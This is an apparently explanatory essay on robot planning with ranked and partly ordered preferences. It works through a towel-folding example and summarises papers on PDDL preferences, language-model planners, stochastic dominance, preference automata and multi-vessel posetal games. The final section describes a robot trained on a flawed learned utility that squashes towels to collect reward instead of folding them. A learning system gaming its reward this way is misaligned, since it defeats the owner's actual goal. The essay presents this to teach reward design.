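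Shukla and colleagues' causal model started from what the system observed and grew as the robot gained experience. For a towel, a video of a person might suggest that bringing two corners together changes it from state F to state H. The robot might then discover through its own attempts that, with its gripper, it drops the cloth unless it grips both corners.

When the robot moved from t-shirts to clothes it had never seen, the ranking had to identify a good result on a garment with a different shape, and the causal model had to predict how that garment would fold. The paper's abstract gives no success rate, and Zhu and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the paper, call the work a proof of concept. The work is therefore better evidence that the parts can work together than that they do so reliably.

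Shukla and Liu (2017) published *Cloth folding videos*, a set of 45 videos to help researchers compare learning methods on a common task. The dataset's description doesn't link it to the robot experiments, so the robot may have learned from a different number of videos. *Utility Learning, Non-Markovian Planning, and Task-Oriented Programming Language*, a dissertation from the same university, also describes a physical robot learning to fold clothes from a few visual observations. It applies the same framework to a chatbot that learns dialogue policies from a few transcripts, and reports better results than the statistical techniques of the time.

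Recent folding robots have used far more data than the 2017 robot. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) reports a 90% success rate on a random t-shirt. The company used eight two-armed robots, about 131 hours of demonstrations and more than 5,000 GPU hours. Without a success rate for the 2017 robot, it is hard to tell how much the extra data improved reliability.

A robot's physical skill still limits which states it can reach. In *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), a robot had to fold a pair of trousers twice and put them in place. It made the first fold in 18 of 20 trials, and in 14 of those it also made the second fold and placed the trousers correctly. An existing robot policy, π0.5, completed the task in 6 of 20 trials. In the four trials where the new system made only the first fold, giving N a higher utility wouldn't have made the second succeed, but a ranking could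 help such a robot decide whether to keep the first fold or try again.

### Adding the cost of actions

So far the robot has ignored effort, so it would spend an hour on a slightly neater fold. Planning for net benefit corrects this by choosing the plan that maximises

U(final state) − Σ cost(action),

where the sum runs over all the actions in the plan.

Suppose the utilities of C, F, H and N are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The action costs are 0.4 for spreading the towel, 0.6 for the first fold, and 1.5 for the second, which is fiddlier. The last column of the table shows the results with the utility of N changed to 6.

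| Final state | Utility | Total cost from C | Net benefit | Net benefit if U(N) = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, crumpled on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F, flat on the table | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| H, folded in half | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N, folded neatly | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

With the original utilities, H beats N by 1 to 0.5. With the new ones, N beats H by 3.5 to 1, though the states are in the same order. The second fold is worth making only if U(N) − U(H) is more than 1.5, and the owner's order shows only that this gap is above zero. An order alone is enough to choose between two states only when the better one takes no more effort to reach.

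A cardinal utility isn't quite enough either, because its unit is arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by ten preserves the relative gaps but changes the plan, because N's net benefit would then be 27.5 and H's only 19. The engineer needs to express utilities and costs in the same unit, such as minutes of the owner's time.

An ordinary minimum-cost planner can also maximise net benefit if the engineer adds a final action, "stop", whose cost is the highest utility minus the utility of the current state. With the original utilities, stopping at H adds 3 − 2 = 1, for a total cost of 2, and stopping at N adds 0, for a total of 2.5, so the lowest-cost plan ends at H. A search that always extends the lowest-cost partial plan finds this plan without considering what the robot could do after N.

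When actions have costs, a robot that replans can keep repeating an action that fails, because each new plan ignores the costs already incurred. From F, folding once offers a gain of 1 for a cost of 0.6, and after each failure the next attempt looks just as good. If the fold fails ten times, the robot has incurred a total cost of 6 without any gain. To prevent this, the robot has to use the failures to update its action model.

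The sizes of the gaps between utilities still matter if we set a time limit instead of converting effort into utility. Suppose the costs are minutes, two towels lie crumpled on the floor, and the robot has two and a half minutes. If we can add the utilities of the two towels, then with the original numbers the robot should fold both in half, for a total of 4. If the utility of N is 6 instead, the robot should fold one neatly and leave the other on the floor.

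The costs can be measured or predicted. Bradley (2025), in a thesis on robot planning, used images to predict whether actions that enter unknown space are feasible and how much they will cost. In experiments, planning with these predictions completed tasks in unknown environments significantly faster than methods based on simple rules. A laundry robot might similarly learn that a thick bath towel takes longer to fold than a thin tea towel.

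### Measuring the gaps

The most direct way to measure the gap between two states is to ask what the owner would give up to get the better one. In the towel example, the engineer can ask, "Would you wait another minute and a half for a neat fold instead of a half-fold?" The answer settles the choice, even if the engineer doesn't know the exact gap.

If the time the robot's actions take changes often, measuring the gap more precisely can save questions later. Suppose the owner would wait between zero and eight minutes. The robot asks about four minutes, then about two or six depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Four answers narrow it to half a minute. The result is in minutes, so the robot can compare it directly with the time its actions take.

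Gambles can measure several gaps between states on one scale. The engineer sets U(C) to 0 and U(N) to 1, then offers the owner a choice between H for certain and a gamble that gives N with probability p and C otherwise. If the owner has no preference when p is 0.6, then U(H) is 0.6. The engineer needs one more question to relate the scale to effort. If the owner would wait up to ten minutes to get N instead of C, the gap between C and N is worth ten minutes. The gap between H and N is 0.4 of that, or four minutes, so the second fold is worth the 1.5 minutes it takes.

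People may find it easier to compare complete results, such as "a neat towel after five minutes" and "a half-folded towel after one". An engineer can fit their answers with a model of the form U(s) − k × minutes, where k is the utility lost per minute. If the owner chooses each option equally often, the neat towel's utility exceeds the half-folded towel's by 4k. People still only have to choose between two options, but the method assumes, as the Bradley–Terry model does, that they hesitate because the options are closely matched.

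Each of these calculations also assumes that every minute matters equally. An owner expecting guests in three minutes may be willing to wait two minutes but strongly object to waiting four. The engineer can handle this by making the penalty for waiting depend on the deadline, or by adding "ready before the guests arrive" to the state description.

### Soft preferences in planning languages

The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, is a standard way to describe planning problems to software. The engineer specifies the actions, the goal and the facts that can be true of the world. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which become true afterward. For example, folding a towel requires it to be flat on the table and leaves it folded in half.

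A goal in basic PDDL is a hard constraint, so a plan that doesn't achieve it is invalid. PDDL 3 added preferences, which are soft constraints. The user would like the plan to satisfy them but accepts one that doesn't if satisfying them would raise the action cost too much or conflict with something else. Each preference can have a weight, and the planner minimises the total action cost plus the weights of the preferences the plan violates.

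The towel's utilities can be written as three preferences with a weight of 1 each: the towel is off the floor, it has at least one fold, and it has a neat second fold. Leaving it at C violates all three, for a total of 3. F violates two and has a cost of 0.4, for a total of 2.4. The totals for H and N are 2 and 2.5, so H has the lowest total and is still the best choice. Changing the utility of N from 3 to 6 means raising the weight of the third preference from 1 to 4.

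This format is easier to read than a list of scores, but it can hide comparisons. If the drawer had room, a stuffed towel would satisfy "off the floor" and violate the other two preferences, as a flat one does. The engineer's choice of wording alone would then rank S equal to F.

Preferences can also concern the path, such as the order in which the robot folds the parts of a shirt. The planner can weigh these preferences against the final state and the action costs, but it needs a weight for each. Like the gaps between ranked states, these weights measure how much one option is preferred to another.

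Separating hard constraints from soft ones protects the requirements that a user can't trade away. Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) object in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* that a single score mixes the two. In one of their examples, a robot must pick up every small object from the floor, and the user has preferences about the order and where each object goes. If one score covered both the requirement and the preferences, the robot could leave a toy on the floor because doing so satisfied enough of the preferences.

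### Learning soft preferences from questions

Narcomey and colleagues assumed that the robot already knew the hard constraints and tried to learn the soft ones. Their simulated robot set a table in an apartment. Users could have preferences about whether cupboards and other containers were open or closed at the end, how many of them the robot operated, and the order in which it did its sub-tasks.

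Each question showed two ways of completing the task, and the user chose one or expressed no preference. One answer can have several explanations. Suppose that in the first version the robot closes the cupboards and serves snacks before setting out the dishes, and in the second it does neither. A user who picks the first version may care about the cupboards, the snacks or both.

A neural network received ten such questions with their answers and predicted the user's preferences on all three matters. The researchers trained it on 60% of about 2.6 million simulated examples. They compared training it on the simulated user's actual preferences with training it on a probability distribution over all the preferences that could have produced the same answers. When the answers were perfectly consistent, training on the distribution led the network to predict all three preferences correctly 72% of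 the time, compared with 68% for training on the actual preferences.

They also made the simulated users inconsistent. The probability of choosing a plan was proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost measured how badly the plan fit the user's preferences, so a lower β meant noisier choices. The table compares a network trained on slightly noisy answers with a baseline that picked at random from all the preferences consistent with every answer.

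| Noise in the answers | Network trained with β = 10 | Consistency baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 90% |
| β = 10 | 65% | 53% |
| β = 1 | 22% | 7% |
| β = 0.5 | 17% | 6% |

The baseline does best when users make no mistakes, but one wrong answer can eliminate the user's true preferences. If two plans differ in cost by 1 and β is 1, a user picks the better-fitting plan 73% of the time, so the chance of getting all ten such answers right is about 4%. The network is less sensitive to mistakes because it doesn't require every answer to fit.

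Still, Narcomey and colleagues describe β = 1 as a typical noise level, and at that level the network was wrong about 78% of the simulated users. They didn't test it with people. The questions were fixed in advance, so choosing more informative ones or repeating those with surprising answers might help.

The researchers also gave all three preferences equal importance, so their method doesn't distinguish a user who cares intensely about closed cupboards and only slightly about the order of tasks from one with the opposite concerns. This matters when preferences conflict. If every cupboard starts open, a user who wants them closed but also wants the robot to operate as few as possible can't have both. The network can identify the conflict, but without weights, the planner can't resolve it as the user would.

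### Planners that use language models

Another way to obtain a planning problem is to have a language model derive it from an owner's description in ordinary words. But a model that writes the whole plan can easily include impossible actions, such as folding a towel before picking it up. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to interpret the instruction, find the relevant objects, and write goals and constraints. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, then searches for actions whose preconditions hold.

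Every type of object and every relation in OntoPlan's description of the building has an exact counterpart in PDDL, which removes the translation step where mismatches can arise. OntoPlan also infers simple consequences, such as that anything the robot carries is in the same place as the robot.

For a large job, OntoPlan breaks the goal into ordered sub-goals and solves them one at a time. After each one, it simulates the effects and updates its description of the world. It keeps the parts of the final goal it has already achieved as requirements, so later plans don't undo them. Each search includes only the objects that matter to the sub-goal, the robot's state and the routes between rooms. This avoids searching over every possible arrangement of objects in a building that has more than a thousand.

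Nam and colleagues tested the system on 150 handwritten tasks in five indoor environments, each at three sizes. They compared it with two earlier language-model planners, SayPlan and DELTA, using the same language model and 16 basic actions for all three.

| System | Task success | Language-model tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| OntoPlan | 89% | 18,100 |
| SayPlan | 27% | 216,000 |
| DELTA | 13% | 100,600 |

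A plan counted as successful only if it ran from beginning to end and passed every check on the final state and the path to it. One task was to wash a t-shirt lying on a bed and put it back. The t-shirt would end up on the bed even if the robot did nothing, so the test also checked that it had been in the washer while the washer was on.

These figures measure symbolic plans, which a program checked by applying each action's stated effects. They don't measure physical skills such as gripping a t-shirt, and the planner started with the complete state of each building. All three systems used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, so newer models might change the gap between them. The results support separating interpretation from planning, but they don't show whether a system can learn what its owner prefers.

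OntoPlan takes hard constraints from the instruction. If the owner asks the robot to open every door except the one to the home office, the system adds a "violation flag" that becomes true if the office door ever opens. The planner may return only plans that keep the flag false. To make the constraint soft, an engineer could let the flag become true but penalize plans in which it does. The planner would also need to consider cost, since the version Nam and colleagues tested uses a fast search that doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost plan.

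A language model can't infer the size of that penalty from an instruction that doesn't specify it. A user who says "Fold the towels neatly if it doesn't take too long" prefers neat towels and would give up neatness to save time, but hasn't said how long is too long. When an instruction is ambiguous, OntoPlan already asks follow-up questions, such as which book the user was reading yesterday. A robot with the same ability could ask how many extra minutes a neat fold is worth.

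## Planning when outcomes are uncertain or incomparable

Cloth can slip and most drawers have room, but so far the robot has planned as if each action had one known result and the drawer were full. When folds can fail, the robot can't choose a final state, only a policy that gives each final state some probability. When the drawer has room, the owner has never compared some of those states.

### Why an order is not enough

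Even when the owner has ranked every outcome, chance can make it hard to choose between policies. Drago and colleagues show this with three outcomes for a towel, ranked from best to worst: N (folded neatly), H (folded in half) and F (flat on the table). A careful policy ends at N half the time and at H the other half. A bold policy ends at N 80% of the time, but in the other 20% the towel comes undone and ends at F.

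| Utilities of N, H and F | Careful policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 4, 2, −2 | 3 | 2.8 |

Both sets of utilities keep the owner's order but favour different policies, as happened earlier with the risky second fold.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what more the owner has to supply, which is a set of preferences between gambles. These must satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the owner can compare any two gambles.
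- Transitivity: the comparisons never go round in a circle.
- Continuity: if N is better than H and H is better than F, some gamble between N and F is exactly as good as H.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them is better.

If the axioms hold, the owner prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, for a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Continuity guarantees that, for some probability of N, the owner is indifferent between H and a gamble on F or N, so the engineer can measure the function with gambles as described earlier. With utilities of 4, 2 and 0, H is halfway between F and N, while with 4, 2 and −2 it is two-thirds of the way from the worst outcome to the best.

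Both policies end at N at least half the time, and the independence axiom lets us cancel that half from each. We can then ask the owner to choose between H for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of N and a 40% chance of F. If the owner would take H, the robot should use the careful policy. This one answer is enough to choose a policy, so we don't need an exact utility for H.

People don't always follow the independence axiom, though. In 1953 Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate it, typically because they give extra weight to a guaranteed result. Cancelling the shared half made H a guaranteed result, so the short question may make the careful policy look better than the full question would. Describing both whole policies to the owner avoids this but makes the question harder.

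### A test that uses only the order

The engineer can sometimes do without the gambles. One policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that keeps the owner's order. Nobody could try all those functions, but Drago and colleagues prove that a simple check is equivalent. It adds up each policy's outcome probabilities from the best outcome downward, and the first policy dominates if its running total is never lower than the second's.

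The careful policy has running totals of 0.5, 1 and 1, and the bold policy has 0.8, 0.8 and 1. The bold policy is higher at the first total and the careful policy at the second, so neither dominates. If a better grip let the robot reach N 60% of the time and H 40%, its policy would have totals of 0.6, 1 and 1 and would dominate the careful policy whatever the utilities.

To see why the test works, number the outcomes from 1 (best) to n (worst) and let Cₖ be the running total after k of them. Then

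expected utility = Uₙ + Σ (Uₖ − Uₖ₊₁) · Cₖ, for k from 1 to n − 1.

Every gap Uₖ − Uₖ₊₁ is positive, so higher running totals raise a policy's expected utility. But if one policy has a lower total than another at some k, a utility function with a large enough gap there gives it the lower expected utility.

Another of Drago and colleagues' examples has four outcomes. One policy gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, from best to worst, and another gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The differences between their running totals are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.1. With utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the gap between adjacent outcomes is always 1, so the first policy's expected utility is higher by 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2. With utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 1, the last gap is 7, so the difference becomes 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the second policy is better. The policies are therefore incomparable even though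 the owner has ranked every outcome, because the ranking doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps.

The check takes a single pass through the list of outcomes. It is often inconclusive, because any policy that raises the chance of the best outcome but also raises the chance of a bad one will fail it.

### Dominance when some states are unranked

For a partial order, Drago and colleagues require the running totals to pass the test in every linear extension, meaning every complete ranking consistent with the partial order. The towel example has four linear extensions. All four rank S (stuffed in the drawer) above C (crumpled on the floor), and they differ only in how far above C they place S.

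Suppose the robot has three plans:

- The folding plan ends at N 60% of the time and at H 40%.
- The mixed plan puts the towel in the drawer when folding goes badly. It ends at N 50% of the time, H 20% and S 30%.
- The hasty plan ends at N 40% of the time, H 20%, S 30% and C 10%.

The table compares the folding plan with the mixed plan.

| Ranking, best to worst | Folding plan, running totals | Mixed plan, running totals | Dominant plan |
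|---|---|---|---|
| N, H, F, S, C | 0.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1 | folding |
| N, H, S, F, C | 0.6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1, 1 | folding |
| N, S, H, F, C | 0.6, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | neither |
| S, N, H, F, C | 0, 0.6, 1, 1, 1 | 0.3, 0.8, 1, 1, 1 | mixed |

The rankings disagree, so neither plan dominates the other. The hasty plan is the mixed plan with a tenth of the probability moved from N to C, so the mixed plan dominates it in all four rankings. The folding plan doesn't dominate the hasty plan, even though the hasty plan sometimes leaves the towel on the floor, because an owner who liked the drawer best might accept that risk. Drago and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy strictly dominates it. If these are the only three plans available, the folding and mixed plans are both optimal.

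### How hard the test is

A partial order over many outcomes can have too many linear extensions to check one at a time. Drago and colleagues have no polynomial-time method for partial orders and conjecture that the problem is computationally hard.

The conjecture looks too pessimistic when we can list the outcomes. The top-ranked states in a linear extension always form a set that contains every state preferred to one of its members, and every such set is at the top of some linear extension. Policy A therefore dominates policy B under all the extensions exactly when A gives every such set at least as much probability as B does. There can be a great many of these sets too, but a standard result about network flows lets us avoid checking each one. It shows that A dominates B exactly when we can turn B's probabilities into A's by moving probability only from worse states to better ones, and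 fast algorithms can check whether this is possible.

For example, moving 10% of the probability from C up to N turns the hasty plan into the mixed plan. No upward moves turn the mixed plan into the folding plan, because 30% would have to move from S to N or H, and the owner ranks neither above S.

The time this takes grows at most polynomially with the number of outcomes. That is manageable for five towel states but not for trajectories, whose number can grow exponentially with the length of the job. The conjecture could still be right if we measure difficulty by the size of the robot's world model instead of the number of outcomes.

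Checking only the two rankings that were enough to store the towel order as pairs of numbers saves time and works for that order, but it can fail for others. Suppose a table, a chair and a drawer are each a better place for a towel than the floor, and the owner hasn't ranked them against each other. One policy uses them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Another uses each with probability 0.3 and leaves the towel on the floor with probability 0.1. The first policy passes the test for "table, chair, drawer, floor" and for "drawer, chair, table, floor", and these two rankings together represent the order exactly. But an owner who liked the chair far more than anything else would want the second policy.

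### A planner for goals that can't all be compared

Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2022), in *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals*, built incomparability into a planner. Their example is a robot bee that pollinates a garden belonging to a man called Bob. Its battery lasts 12 steps, it can't pollinate in the rain, and it has to hide whenever a wandering bird enters its square. Bob distinguishes four outcomes:

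- p₁: tulips, then at least one other kind of flower
- p₂: two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids
- p₃: tulips only
- p₄: no tulips, and at most one of the other two kinds

He likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and he hasn't ranked p₂ against p₃.

The outcomes depend on the order of events, so the robot needs some memory. Rahmani and colleagues provide this memory with a preference automaton. It works like a reward machine, but it sorts its memory states into classes and puts a partial order on the classes instead of assigning rewards. Bob's automaton has six memory states in four classes.

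The planner takes this automaton and a model of the garden that includes all its probabilities. It combines each state of the garden with each memory state. For each class, it sets one objective, the probability of ending in that class or a better one. It looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on one. To find them, it gives each objective a weight and maximises the weighted sum by ordinary dynamic programming.

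The combined model had 36,649 states and took about seven minutes to build. The researchers drew 100 random sets of weights and got 100 policies, none of which dominated another. The table shows how often three of these policies led to each outcome.

| Weights | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.17, 0.21, 0.12 | 24% | 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 0.16, 0.11, 0.04, 0.69 | 15% | 56% | 27% | 2% |
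| 0.07, 0.65, 0.04, 0.25 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Even with large weights on p₁, the robot achieved it less than a quarter of the time, because rain or the bird usually delayed it by too many steps. If the robot tries for p₁ but runs out of battery after the tulips, it has achieved p₃, which explains the 74%.

Each set of weights defines a utility function, in which an outcome's utility is the sum of the weights of the objectives it satisfies. The top row of the table therefore gives p₁ to p₄ utilities of 1, 0.29, 0.33 and 0.12. The planner leaves incomparable outcomes unranked when it decides which policies are acceptable, but the random weights then rank them. Equal weights don't avoid this. With equal weights and precise motors, the robot achieved p₃ 70% of the time and p₂ 5%. When the researchers made its movements unreliable, so that it reached the intended square only 70% of the time,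 it achieved p₂ 82% of the time and p₃ 12% with the same weights.

### Three ways to compare risky policies

This planner's definition of dominance is also looser than Drago and colleagues', because it checks only sets of the form "this outcome or anything better". Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, compare this "weak" order with two others. The "strong" order checks every set that includes, for each outcome in it, all better outcomes, so it matches the test with all linear extensions. The "weak*" order checks the probability of avoiding each outcome and everything worse.

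The three orders can each give a different result for the same two policies. In an example from the paper, applied here to Bob's outcomes, a cautious policy gives p₂ 50% of the time, p₃ 30% and p₄ 20%. A risky policy gives p₁ 30% of the time, p₂ 20% and p₄ 50%. The weak order ranks the risky policy higher, the weak* order ranks the cautious one higher, and the strong order ranks neither above the other.

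The weak order ignores the risky policy's 50% chance of the worst outcome. It compares only the probabilities of getting a given outcome or anything better, and no choice of outcome makes that set p₁, p₂ and p₃. If Bob's utilities were 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the cautious policy would have an expected utility of 0.72 and the risky one 0.48, so the weak order would have discarded the better policy. The planner's weights have the same problem. Because they can't be negative, they always make p₁ and p₄ together worth at least as much as p₂ and p₃ together, which isn't true of these utilities.

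Rahmani and colleagues note that the strong order is reputed to give conservative results. It leaves more policies undominated, so it settles fewer choices between them. But an engineer who switches to a looser order to get a decision is making a judgment about risk, and the owner should have a say in that judgment.

The 2024 paper also shows how to build the automaton from written goals. Each goal is a temporal logic formula, such as "tulips eventually, and no daisies before then". A run can satisfy several goals at once, and the method compares runs by the highest-ranked goals they satisfy. If the owner ranks "fold the towel" above "close the drawer", the method treats a run that does both the same as one that only folds the towel. An owner who wants both has to add "fold the towel and close the drawer" as a separate goal.

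### Learning the automaton from comparisons

Few owners could write such formulas. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) therefore presents a way to learn both the goals and their order from people's answers. The input is a list of pairs of event sequences, and each pair has one of three labels: equally good, one better, or incomparable. The output is a preference automaton that agrees with every label. The method can directly use answers from a "cannot compare" button, which a Bradley–Terry model cannot represent because it puts all outcomes on a single utility scale.

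The algorithm first works out a partial order from the answers. It then builds a tree with one branch for each event sequence in the sample, and merges memory states that it can treat alike. Rahmani and Fu want the smallest automaton that fits, but they prove that even deciding whether one with at most k memory states exists is NP-complete. Their proof reduces from an older problem, finding a small automaton that accepts some given sequences and rejects others. The older problem is a case of the new one in which all accepted sequences are equally good, all rejected sequences are equally good, and every accepted sequence is better than every rejected one.

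A small automaton can fit an owner's answers without capturing the preference behind them. The owner in the earlier example wanted the robot to make both folds with the same arm, so aa and bb (left twice, right twice) were better than ab and ba. Suppose the owner says that aa and bb are equally good, ab and ba are equally good, and aa is better than ab. A two-state automaton that records whether the robot has used its right arm an odd or even number of times fits all three answers. But on a job with four folds, it would rank abab as highly as aaaa, even though the robot changes arms three times in abab.

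Rahmani and Fu define a "characteristic" sample as one that contains enough of the right comparisons. From such a sample, their algorithm provably recovers the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one. They demonstrate the method on the robot bee's garden. The guarantee depends on correct answers because the automaton has to match every label. A household that sometimes presses the wrong button would need a method that tolerates errors.

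### Priorities that depend on the situation

Some outcomes look incomparable only because the preference between them changes with circumstances. An owner might prefer a towel in the drawer when guests are coming and on the table otherwise. The owner's answers would contradict each other if pooled, but the ranking within each situation is complete.

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) addresses planning when the priority order of objectives depends on the context. The input is a set of objectives, a set of contexts and a priority order of the objectives for each context. The orders are lexicographic, so no gain in a lower-priority objective can make up for a loss in a higher-priority one. For instance, a self-driving taxi might put speed first on ordinary streets and comfort first on a road full of potholes.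 The contexts also have a priority order, in case a state belongs to two of them.

The algorithm computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, then combines them by using, in each state, the policy for that state's context. The combined policy can loop. For example, suppose the robot puts neatness first when the towel is in the drawer and speed first when it is on the table. The robot takes the towel out and spreads it on the table, then stuffs it back in the drawer, and repeats. To prevent this, the algorithm looks for states from which the robot can never reach its goal. If it finds any, it replans the lowest-priority contexts while holding the rest fixed, then moves up to higher-priority ones until no such states remain.

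The researchers tested the method in three simulated settings: an underwater robot collecting samples near coral, a warehouse robot and the taxi. The table shows how often each version reached the goal.

| Version | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined policies without repair | 88% | 83% | 95% |
| With repair | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With repair, contexts inferred from 10 demonstrations | 97% | 96% | 63% |

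A small wheeled robot then tried the warehouse task in a real room. Averaged over five trials, it reached its goal only with the repair step. The taxi's 63% had a standard deviation of 36 points, so guessing the context wrongly can undo most of the benefit. The method produces one policy and leaves no comparisons open. This suits an owner whose priorities depend on the context, but someone who can't compare a tidy room with an uncreased towel in any context would have to invent an order for each one.

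### Several vehicles with partly ordered rules

The law also leaves some options unranked. The international rules for preventing collisions at sea require a vessel to give way to some vessels and hold its course for others, and avoiding a collision comes before both duties. The rules cover only two vessels at a time, so they don't specify what a captain should do when giving way to one ship means changing course in front of another.

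*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) treats such encounters as posetal games ("poset" is short for partially ordered set). Each vessel scores outcomes on several metrics, and a partial order records which metrics matter more. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every metric on which it does worse, it does better on some more important metric. If "tidy room" and "uncreased towel" were metrics with neither ranked above the other, this rule would leave S and F incomparable, as the owner did.

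The inputs are a set of possible trajectories for each vessel and a legal guideline. The guideline ranks avoiding collisions above the other two duties and doesn't rank those two against each other. Vessels can add private aims, such as a short route, below the legal ones. The output is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of trajectories in which no vessel could do better by changing only its own.

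The planner finds equilibria without making the vessels reveal their private objectives. In a protocol called belief play, each vessel assumes that the others' objectives include at least obeying the law, computes the equilibria on that assumption and broadcasts them. The equilibria that all the vessels broadcast are exactly the true ones. In a less demanding protocol, the vessels pass around a joint plan and each replaces its own part with its best response, until no vessel changes its part.

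Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters of two to four vessels. No vessels collided in the chosen equilibria, and every breach of a lesser rule was "forced", meaning the vessel couldn't have avoided it without doing worse on a more important or an unranked metric. In one encounter, three vessels met in a triangle, and each had to give way to one neighbour and hold its course for the other. All three turned to starboard, which broke their duty to hold course.

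The standard for "forced" is deliberately lenient. When two duties are unranked, breaking either can count as forced, which is why the triangle had 102 legal equilibria. Adding the vessels' private aims reduced these to 17. After one vessel ranked giving way above holding course, 11 remained, and after another adopted the opposite ranking, 6 remained. No new equilibria appeared at any stage, as a theorem about such games implies.

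Belief play took between 22 and 271 messages in the four encounters where the researchers measured it, while passing a plan around took about 11 to 18 per run. Passing a plan around sometimes reached a worse equilibrium, but with 20 restarts it found the best one in three of the four encounters. The computer checked every combination of routes, up to 164,934 of them. Each simulated vessel committed to its whole route in advance, although real ships revise their routes as they go.

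The researchers choose among the remaining equilibria by adding up the vessels' breaches on a common scale and picking the equilibrium with the smallest total. Ranking equilibria by this total completes the partial order, and it assigns relative weights to duties that the law leaves unranked.

### Ask the owner, or complete the order and act

All these methods can leave several plans that nothing dominates. One view is that the robot should then complete the order and act. Any plan it picks this way respects everything the owner said. Lercher and colleagues' theorem gives the same assurance for groups, since adding priorities never turns an illegal combination into an equilibrium, though it might remove all the existing equilibria. Rahmani and colleagues point out that the robot may have to decide by a deadline while it knows only some of the preferences, for example because it has lost its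 connection to a server. And if the owner can't compare the options, asking may not produce an answer.

The other view is that the robot should ask, because the undominated plans can be very different. With random weights, Bob's plans ranged from one that produced tulips alone three times in four to one that guaranteed two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids. Even if he can't compare the two outcomes, he may want to choose between them himself.

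A robot that completes the order afresh each time it plans can also end up, after several decisions, in a state the owner ranked below the starting one. Suppose the towel is at H. The robot may decide that S is as good as H and put the towel in the drawer, then later decide that F is as good as S and spread the towel on the table. The owner hadn't compared H with S or S with F, but had said that F was worse than H. A robot that completes the order should therefore choose one completion, record it and keep to it until the owner says otherwise.

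I think asking is the better default in a home, provided that the robot asks only what could change its plan. Drago and colleagues suggest studying dominance over only some of the compatible utility functions, and each answer rules some of these functions out. For the folding and mixed plans, the robot should ask whether the owner would rather find the towel folded in half or in the drawer. If the owner prefers the half-fold, S ranks below H and the folding plan dominates, with no need for numbers. If the owner prefers the drawer, the robot can ask whether the drawer also beats a neat fold. If it does, the mixed plan dominates. The robot needs to ask about a gamble only if the owner ranks the drawer between the two folds. It should then ask whether the owner prefers the drawer for certain or a one-in-three chance of a neat fold and otherwise a half-fold. If the owner can't answer or isn't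 there, the robot can fall back on its recorded completion.

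## Training robot policies on a learned ranking

The planners described so far all have a model of what each action does. An engineer may not have such a model for cloth, in which case the robot has to learn a policy by trial and error, without predicting the result of each fold.

The simplest reward is 1 for a neat towel and 0 for anything else. With such a sparse reward, the robot learns nothing until it folds a towel neatly by accident. A robot that chose at random among leaving, spreading, folding and stuffing a crumpled towel would make it neat in three steps once in 64 attempts. A real arm makes hundreds of small movements per attempt, so it might never succeed by chance. A ranking can guide the robot much sooner, because a flat towel already scores higher than a crumpled one.

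### Three uses of U

The engineer can reward the robot at every step with U(s′) or with the change U(s′) − U(s). A third option is to keep the sparse task reward and add the potential term γU(s′) − U(s), with U set to zero at the end of the task. If U is right and every attempt has the same length, all three usually favour a neat towel. But if the robot can choose when to stop, rewarding it with U at every step makes it delay finishing.

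They differ when U is wrong. Suppose the engineer fitted U to photographs taken from above, in which a towel squashed into a rectangle (B) looks like an excellent fold. The scores are 0 for C (crumpled on the floor), 0.3 for F (flat), 0.6 for H (folded in half), 0.8 for N (folded neatly) and 0.9 for B, although the owner thinks B is barely better than C. The robot starts at C, can squash the towel in one step, and has five steps in total, with no discounting.

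| Use of U | Total for squashing the towel | Total for folding it neatly | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at every step | 4.5 | 3.3 | squash |
| Change from step to step | 0.9 | 0.8 | squash |
| Potential added to a reward of 1 for N | 0 | 1 | fold |

Even with the potential, the robot receives 0.9 as soon as it squashes the towel and loses it only at the end of the attempt, so it may squash a lot of towels before it learns to fold. The potential also works only because something other than U is used to check whether the towel is neat. If the engineer gave the task reward whenever U passed 0.75, the robot would also receive it for squashing the towel.

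Discounting removes most of the difference between the other two uses. In a job without end, the discounted total of the changes is

−U(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [U(s₁) + γU(s₂) + γ²U(s₃) + …].

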